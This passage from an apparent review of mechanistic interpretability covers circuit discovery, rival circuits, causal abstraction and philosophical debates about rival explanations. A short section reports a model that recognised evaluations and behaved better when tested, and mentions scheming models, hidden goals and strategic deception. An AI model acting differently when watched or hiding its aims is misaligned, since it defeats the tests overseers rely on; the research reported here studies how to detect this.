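Wu and colleagues show that some of it does shrink. The standard method, a refinement of EAP called EAP-IG, moves gradually from the corrupted input to the clean one. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to an activation, and it weights all steps equally. Their replacement weights each step by how far the activation moves during it. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first of two steps while the activation stays at 0, and the gradient is 0 in the second while the activation rises to 1. The activation moves only when the output doesn't respond to it, so its score should be 0. EAP-IG gives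 it (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, and the new method gives it 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 sentences each, drawn from about 10,000. With the new method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before and were about equally faithful. At least part of the disagreement between earlier circuits was therefore measurement error.

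### Different prompts, different circuits

If a network handles different sentences differently, better estimates won't yield a single circuit for all of them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject–verb agreement, written from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template. They overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Different templates also had separate circuits in the IOI and greater-than tasks.

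These circuits explain different sentences, so they aren't rivals. But according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), averaging over all the sentences can mix several mechanisms into what a researcher then presents as the circuit for the task. The paper proposes clustering the examples, finding a circuit for each cluster and testing each circuit on the other clusters' examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on problems with three operands also worked for problems with two, but the circuit for two operands didn't work for three. In other cases, both circuits worked on each other's examples or neither did.

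Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase the same task in unlimited ways. They also checked models trained to keep most of their weights at zero, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap could simply mean that a smaller network has to reuse its parts.

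Their evidence is mainly low overlap, which can mislead in both directions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco and colleagues traced what each attention head receives from earlier components, using one run per prompt and no patching. IOI prompts again formed clusters, but the same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, corresponding to different ways of identifying the indirect object. Across several languages, the model reused its components for IOI, but the signals were often specific to one language. Comparing only the lists of heads would have missed these differences.

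### Different connections, same computation

The opposite mistake is to treat different connections as different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this mistake in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a simple copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied how common the words in the sequence were in the model's training data, which leaves the task unchanged.

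They used four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of sequences and ran ACDC on each. ACDC is a search program that removes a connection if ablating it changes the output by less than a threshold. Doing this for five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. A researcher who looked only at the connections might conclude that the model processes rare and common words with partly different mechanisms.

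Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether each circuit also worked on the other bands. In the largest model, circuits answered 88% of sequences correctly in the band they came from and 86% in the others. Circuits found with rarer words transferred better, scoring 92% on more common words, while those found with more common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were somewhat larger and contained most of the connections in the others, which may explain the gap. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits found with more common words transferred better in four of the five models.

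The tests that found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words were also run on small transformers, to check that they could detect separate mechanisms where these existed. The transformers were trained on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to recall a memorized answer. Before the search for circuits, ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, repeated searches on the same rule gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits from different rules. The components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests could therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built for the purpose.

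The circuits for the copying task also seem to share a core, but its size depends on how strictly one defines it. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues included every connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model with more than 70 million parameters. The core for subject–verb agreement did almost as well as the full circuits.

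This pattern makes sense if some connections can substitute for others. Suppose a circuit needs connection P and any two of Q, R and S. Three searches might return P, Q, R, then P, Q, S, then P, R, S. A strict intersection of these circuits keeps only P, which doesn't work alone, and discards Q, R and S even though every working circuit needs two of them. Keeping every connection that appears in at least two of the circuits gives P, Q, R and S, which does work.

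The evaluation method can hide these differences between circuits. Many researchers select specific connections but test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components intact. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits this way, the connections common to all conditions reached accuracies between 51% and 99%, depending on the model. When they kept only the selected connections, accuracies ranged from 12% to 62%. The more lenient test makes an incomplete circuit look sufficient and makes circuits with different connections look alike.

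They distinguish three reasons why circuits may vary: the search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may each be enough to reproduce the behaviour, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. The third is possible but unproven, and they note that testing it would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

The shared core may also partly reflect the biases of ACDC, the search program that produced all 75 circuits. As a check, the analysis was repeated with EAP-IG, which selected quite different connections (Jaccard indices of 0.28 to 0.60 against the ACDC circuits). The repeated analysis also showed no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. However, the EAP-IG circuits were much less accurate than ACDC circuits of the same size, so they are weaker evidence about which connections a working circuit needs.

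The apparent size of the shared core also depends on the unit of analysis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for individual examples of the same task. When the units were whole components, a large fraction of each circuit recurred across examples, and ablating the recurring components did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. But the component-level circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so a shared core at this level is not very informative about any particular task. When the units were single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit, but only a small fraction of each circuit recurred across examples.

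### Looking for rivals on purpose

An ordinary search stops at one circuit, so repeated searches may understate how much the alternatives can differ. If the group of components is small enough, a researcher can instead test every subset. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 neurons (4,096 subsets each) in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

He used two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The first step gives "France", and the final answer is "Paris". For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France" in the example). Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

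The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change it, so a researcher could report either one with equal justification.

Yet this has a simple explanation that involves no rival mechanisms. Suppose that the model prefers "Paris" by a margin of 4, and that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by slightly more than 1. Any four neurons are then enough to reverse the preference, which gives 495 different sets of four, many pairs of which share no neurons. If the margin is 7 instead, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. In both cases the list of 12 effects accounts for all the sets, so there is no need to choose between them.

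Yavuz's results fit this account fairly well. The summed effects of single neurons explained 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets, depending on the model, although a group's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum. Subsets with no neuron in common existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. He calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

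The strongest evidence for rival circuits in a language model comes from Chen and colleagues. They searched for a circuit that performs the IOI task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for every connection the first circuit had used. They required each circuit to work with all other connections set to zero, which is stricter than replacing them with average or corrupted values. (They call a subgraph that passes this test a sheaf.) The first two looked like this:

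| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits that performed well, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they added more circuits. Other search methods gave similar results, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on one program.

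They even found a circuit with just three connections. When they prohibited any one of the three, the search still found good circuits, which is evidence against a core that every IOI circuit must contain. This is hard to reconcile with the large shared core in the copying task, but the two studies addressed different questions. ACDC started from the whole model each time and did not discourage reusing connections it had chosen before, so a connection could recur because it was the easiest to find. Chen and colleagues' search was rewarded for avoiding such connections. A core can therefore be typical of the circuits that searches return without being necessary for every possible circuit.

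The metric also made alternatives easier to find, because a circuit gets an IOI sentence right if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", by any margin. Two circuits with perfect accuracy may therefore produce very different logit differences, and neither needs to match the full model's average of 3.56. The good performance of a circuit with three connections may reflect this lenient test as much as it reflects how GPT-2 works.

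Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits coexist while the model operates normally, so they aren't backups of the kind Wang and colleagues found. But they tested each circuit by setting around 96% of the model's connections to zero, which is far from normal operation. The test shows that the circuit can do the task in isolation, though the intact model might do it another way.

In the last row of the table, removing circuit 1 reduces the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of circuit 2's 1,289 connections remain. If circuit 2 were a second working route, as head B was when head A was removed in the toy example, the model should still get most sentences right. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or circuit 2 only works when the rest of the model is silent. Removing only the 96 shared connections from the intact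 model, and separately only the 1,062 that belong to circuit 1 alone, would help distinguish these possibilities.

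## Different algorithms read into the same activations

Researchers who agree on a circuit can still disagree about what its activations represent. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads might pass on a name or a position. Using the theory of causal abstraction, a researcher can test such a claim by writing it as an algorithm and checking whether the algorithm and the network respond to interventions in the same way.

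### When an algorithm matches a network

The theory relates a network to an algorithm through an alignment map, which specifies which activations stand for which values of the algorithm's variables. For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might add the ones digits, set a carry variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and add the carry to the sum of the tens digits. The alignment map might specify that the carry is 1 when a certain activation is positive and 0 when it is negative.

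The match is exact if two procedures always give the same result. In one, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the other, the researcher translates the intervention first and then carries it out on the algorithm. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the requirement is

τ(network after intervention I) = algorithm after intervention ω(I).

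*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything left over.

In practice, researchers measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), as in the XOR experiments described earlier. The input they run is called the base, and the input that supplies the swapped value is the source. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source. The base needs a carry and the source doesn't, so the algorithm's answer changes from 91 to 81. The table adds three more pairs and some invented answers from a network:

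| Base | Source | Carry, base → source | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 | Yes |
| 35 + 12 | 28 + 44 | 0 → 1 | 57 | 57 | Yes |
| 46 + 38 | 17 + 25 | 1 → 1 | 84 | 84 | Yes |
| 52 + 23 | 39 + 16 | 0 → 1 | 85 | 75 | No |

Three of the four pairs agree, so IIA is 75%.

### Learning which activations to swap

A network can spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose two neurons represent a variable by their sum, and their values are (3, 1) on the base input and (1, 5) on the source input. The sum is 4 on the base and 6 on the source. Swapping only the first neuron gives (1, 1), whose sum of 2 matches neither input. To change the sum to 6 and nothing else, a researcher has to keep the difference between the neurons at 2, which gives (4, 2).

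Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such combinations automatically. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the intervention as rotating the base and source activations into new coordinates, swapping some coordinates from the source into the base, and rotating back. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the sum and the difference into separate coordinates, apart from a scaling factor. Training adjusts the rotation so that the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible, and the researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The coordinates that keep their base values can include what Grant and colleagues call a causally irrelevant subspace, where activity has no function in the task. In the original method, the researcher decides how many coordinates to swap, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

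The first results already allowed more than one reading. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) and found perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two things were equal and the other whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "animal". The equality variable couldn't be reduced to anything simpler, but the entailment variable could be broken down into parts that recorded which words were present. The activations aligned with entailment could therefore reasonably be described as representing either entailment or the words. The XOR network discussed earlier, from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), matched two different algorithms perfectly.

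### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation finds only variables that lie along straight directions. There is evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, so rotations may miss some of what a network represents. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them, and a researcher could use any reversible map. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

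1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

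These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce practically every output. The theorem covers interventions that use values from other inputs, the kind IIA measures.

XOR shows how such a map can work. Suppose the algorithm computes XOR as "A or B, but not both". On the input (0, 0), "A or B" and "both" are false, so the algorithm outputs 0. If a researcher gives "A or B" its value from the input (1, 1), it becomes true while "both" stays false, so the algorithm outputs 1.

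Even if the network computes XOR in some other way, a flexible map can put the value of "A or B" in one coordinate and a code for the complete input in another. After the swap, the coordinates contain "true" and the code for (0, 0). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation, including one for which the network answers 1. In that case the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only outputs it.

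Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. They compared the network with an algorithm that checks each pair separately. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the results of these checks are easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was more than 80% even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

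The results for language models were similar. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every step, whereas a rotation came close to perfect only at the end of training. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

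Other results suggest that finding such a map is harder than proving that it exists. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the activations seem to contain the vector. In the IOI task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low for names absent from training, as one would expect if the maps had memorized facts about particular names.

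Researchers who permit only rotations may miss variables that the network uses, but with more complex maps, a high IIA may reflect what the map can do rather than what the network does. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour rotations because IIA followed the network's performance more closely with them, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even with rotations, IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy on the task.

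### Directions that borrow their effect

Rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Suppose a researcher patches from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
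|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with unit 3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base patched along the direction midway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5, so both have perfect IIA. But unit 1 has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is zero on every input. The second patch works because unit 1 differs between the two inputs and unit 2 can affect the output. It also creates an unnatural activation, since unit 2 is no longer zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second patch's success an interpretability illusion.

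They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents the order of the names in IOI sentences, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP, whereas the residual stream carries the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers. The percentages measure how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the right name's logit is on average no higher than the wrong name's.

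| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Most of the direction's effect in the MLP disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that lies in these dimensions. They found a direction with an even stronger effect when they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers don't read made little difference.

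Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject genuine representations. In the toy network, the output ignores any change in the proportions (0, −1, 2), and unit 3 lies partly in that direction:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

When they patch using only the second part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. By this standard, unit 3 is an illusion too, although Makelov and colleagues use it as their example of a faithful direction.

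This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues using the second part at its reduced length, whereas patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1. With the second part rescaled to length 1, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so unit 3 passes the test. The suspicious direction also passes, because only one direction affects this network's single output and both tests patch it. The toy network therefore doesn't show whether the test is sound. The more general objection still holds. Natural activations can vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part.

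Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The logit difference can fall a long way without the answer changing. For instance, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference is halved. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, and three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer.

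Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may match only the trivial algorithm "give the source prompt's answer". This criticism doesn't apply to the indirect object identification (IOI) experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

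When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both sides therefore agree on where GPT-2 small represents the order of the names. They disagree about whether the direction in the MLP is an illusion, and this partly depends on the choice of coordinates. If one rotates units 1 and 2 of the toy network by 45 degrees, its output becomes

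x − x + x.

The suspicious direction now carries a copy of x, another direction cancels it, and unit 3 carries a further copy. This description predicts the result of every patch as well as the original does. Makelov and colleagues accept the algebra but doubt that it describes real transformers. A similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain directions that cancel like this.

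More recent work shows that neither direction has to be disconnected or inactive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call an alignment a parasite feature if it combines two directions with unrelated roles, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that can change the output. Suppose a model represents a subject's gender as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and uses a separate direction to choose between "is" and "are". Patching along a mixture of the two will shift the verb direction whenever the genders differ. With a rotation, a difference of 2 in gender can shift the verb direction by at most 1. A linear map that also stretches the coordinates can make the shift as large as necessary.

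Such a map provably exists if inputs of the same class are close enough together. Otherwise, swapping between two masculine subjects could also change the verb. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

In Pythia-1B, a map of this kind made it look as if feminine subjects required plural verbs, a rule the model doesn't follow. This false match does little harm because nobody would propose the rule, but the carry variable is a more serious case because it is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but searches using rotations fail to find a carry variable in it. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues let the map stretch just two coordinates, they could control the tens digit as the algorithm predicts.

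They then removed these two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. The rest of the model may have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that the model adds without this variable. In further tests, they used the same carry signal to change the answer by numbers other than 10. IIA for the carry algorithm can therefore be high even if the network doesn't use the carry variable that the map found.

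### Tests with too little variety

An algorithm can also match a network because the test inputs don't vary enough. Suppose a network receives two numbers, copies the first to a hidden unit and outputs that unit's value. A researcher tests it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and proposes an algorithm that copies the second number to a variable and outputs that variable. If the alignment map matches the variable with the hidden unit, the algorithm passes every test. Setting the unit and the variable to 1 makes both outputs 1, and setting them to 0 makes both outputs 0. But on the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 and the algorithm outputs 0.

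The researcher could restrict the explanation to cases where the two numbers are equal. Such restrictions are often reasonable, because a mechanism may work on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones. Every prediction would then be correct, but the explanation would still give the wrong number as the cause of the output.

One could also reply that all explanations have this weakness. For any finite set of tests, someone could build a second network that behaves identically on all of them but differently on one new input. Ruling this out requires assumptions about how networks behave on untested inputs, which causal abstraction doesn't provide.

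Testing (1, 0) would reveal the mistake in the toy case, but in text or images, researchers may not know which features always occur together. Khanzadeh and colleagues, for example, trained networks on images of coloured digits in which hue and shape always matched.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

Some of the algorithms that match a network may differ only in how people describe them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation, without first having to find out what it is. Their procedure, called Congruity, has four steps:

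1. Make a variant of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. For each of the two networks, score 1 if it is at least as similar to its own variant as to the other network, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

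If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n and the result are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the result is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between transformers based on the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity also reflects how similar two programs are.

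On the IOI task, earlier research had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess at the reason. They also compared GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its ability to identify parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all words and symbols, but clearly higher when the next symbol was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend heavily on grammar.

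They also prove limits on how much two interpretations can differ. Let D be the distance between the interpretations, measured by comparing their possible implementations, and let d be the dissimilarity of the two networks' activations. In simplified notation,

(d − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + e + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here e combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in relating activations to outputs linearly. L is how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations, and ω is the error in recovering the circuit from them. Each κ is the greatest difference between two implementations of the same interpretation.

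The lower limit means that very different activations imply different interpretations, provided that e and L are small. The upper limit is useful only if the interpretations are detailed. An interpretation that specifies little more than the correct outputs can be implemented in very different ways, so κ is large and similar activations are weak evidence of similar interpretations.

This approach can show that two networks work alike, but not which algorithm they use. It also depends on disputable choices. To make variants, a researcher needs to know which components are outside the circuit, but a network may have several circuits that perform equally well. Whether a network implements an interpretation also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva note that without restrictions on the maps, the theorem from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* applies to their definition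 too.

### Alignment maps and latent variables

Structural equation models often include latent variables, which researchers infer from other measurements. A psychologist might explain test scores by verbal and numerical ability, for instance. If these abilities are uncorrelated, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables, which the psychologist might call general ability and a leaning towards numbers. The table shows how strongly each variable affects two tests:

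| | Verbal ability | Numerical ability | General ability | Leaning towards numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.566 | −0.424 |
| Arithmetic test | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.566 | 0.424 |

With the first pair of variables, the correlation between the tests is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14. With the second pair, it is 0.566² − 0.424², which is also 0.14. The two pairs give the same correlations for any number of tests, so researchers can't tell from correlations between scores which pair is right. They usually avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance that certain latent variables don't affect certain tests.

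Rotating the hidden units of the toy network is the same mathematical operation. Nobody can raise a person's general ability by one unit while holding their leaning towards numbers constant, but in a network, an alignment map defines each variable exactly in terms of activations that a researcher can record and change. The researcher can patch along either of two candidate directions, and the effects will usually differ.

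An unrestricted map removes this advantage, because the map also determines what it means to set a variable. The result resembles the mediation model, which fits any data perfectly. With rotations, the match can fail, as it did for the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, so a success is at least some evidence. Unlike AIC and BIC, IIA does not penalize complexity, so a simple rotation and a deep nonlinear map can get the same score even though the nonlinear map could have matched almost any algorithm.

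## When several valid explanations are a problem

Researchers sometimes find several circuits or algorithms that pass the same tests on the same network. Whether this is a problem depends on how they want to use an explanation and whether the explanations contradict each other. Philosophers of science have long argued about both points, because several theories of nature can also fit the same evidence.

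### Rival theories in science

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or another combination that adds up to $10. Similarly, scientific evidence can fit several theories. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination.

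Sometimes no possible evidence could decide between two theories. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. In other cases the underdetermination is transient, meaning that the theories fit all the evidence so far but predict different results for an experiment that nobody has done. Many cases where several circuits fit the evidence equally well are of this kind. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that even underdetermination that seems permanent may be resolved, because new instruments change what scientists can observe.

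Researchers have found rival explanations of neural networks, such as the 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network. These meet the demand Philip Kitcher made of the sceptic, "give us a rival explanation". Many philosophers likewise see no reason to doubt a theory because of rivals nobody has found. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that a lack of known rivals is reassuring. When Aristotelian, Cartesian and Newtonian mechanics were each dominant, the evidence for each also supported later theories nobody had yet thought of. He concedes that this history is fallible evidence about present theories.

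### Explanations as tools

According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, science aims for theories whose claims about observable phenomena are all true. A theory can meet that aim even if a rival has the same observable consequences. A pragmatist about neural networks can similarly consider an explanation good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, even if another would work equally well.

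Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a practical case for this view. The company's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks, and the main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism. Another direction might have worked as well, but that wouldn't have made the result less useful.

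The team recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which use current models to stand in for a goal on future ones. Some test understanding directly. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. By this argument, pragmatists still have to exclude some rival explanations. Google DeepMind recognizes the danger. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The pragmatic view is therefore convincing when rival explanations agree on every case someone will face, but researchers rarely know that they do.

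### Explanations as claims about the network

For a realist, the claim that a network relies on head A and not on head B is true or false, whatever its use. Two incompatible claims can't both be true, even if both fit every test so far. This position is easier to defend for networks than for much of physics, because researchers can record and change every activation.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that a causal explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened on its causes. By this standard, two explanations differ in substance if they predict different results for some possible intervention, even one that nobody has tried. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention, the standard gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

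In the post *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, a researcher at OpenAI gives two practical reasons for seeking full understanding. First, a model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims, may behave just like a trustworthy one. Second, people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. The researcher compares working without full understanding to fixing software by changing settings until it runs.

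It also reports that OpenAI's researchers can explain behaviours about as complex as the IOI task with half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. However, they trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining existing ones, and a small circuit can still be one of several valid explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why simplicity may not be enough to choose between explanations. As in the earlier OR-gate example, suppose that heads A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1 and that either alone reproduces the behaviour. They are equally small and play identical roles, so no rule that treats the heads alike can choose between them. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out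 the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both. The paper concludes that such experiments matter particularly to realists, who need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

### Explanations for different purposes

Pluralists point out that many explanations that seem to compete answer different questions. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) gives the example of a rainbow. One explanation derives it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, while another follows the sun's rays into raindrops that refract them. Nobody has to choose between the two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts explanations of a network as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way.

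It is harder to say whether two descriptions conflict when they answer the same question. Physicists can describe a weight on a spring in two ways. The Lagrangian version uses its position x and velocity v, and the Hamiltonian version uses its position and momentum p. With mass m and spring stiffness k, the two central quantities are

- L = ½mv² − ½kx²
- H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

Both descriptions give the same law of motion, mass × acceleration = −kx, and p = mv converts one into the other.

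Physicists usually regard Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as two forms of one theory, but some philosophers disagree. Curiel (2011) argues in *Classical Mechanics is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian* that the two have different geometrical structures and that the Lagrangian one is more natural. According to Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala, Jill North has favoured the Hamiltonian version because it needs less mathematical structure, while others have shown that the two are equivalent in a precise sense for one class of systems.

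The dispute is partly about what a theory's content is. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Thomas Barrett that any method of identifying a theory's content also commits us to a standard for when two theories are equivalent. Similarly, whether two claims about circuits conflict depends on whether each is about sufficiency or about what the network relies on.

The difference between two explanations is harmless for any experiment if researchers can translate every state and every intervention from one into the other, as with p = mv, and always get the same prediction. For example, swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout a circuit changes no predictions. But the claim that the S-inhibition heads pass on only a name and the claim that they pass on only a position can't be translated this way, because they predict different results when a researcher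 reverses one signal and keeps the other.

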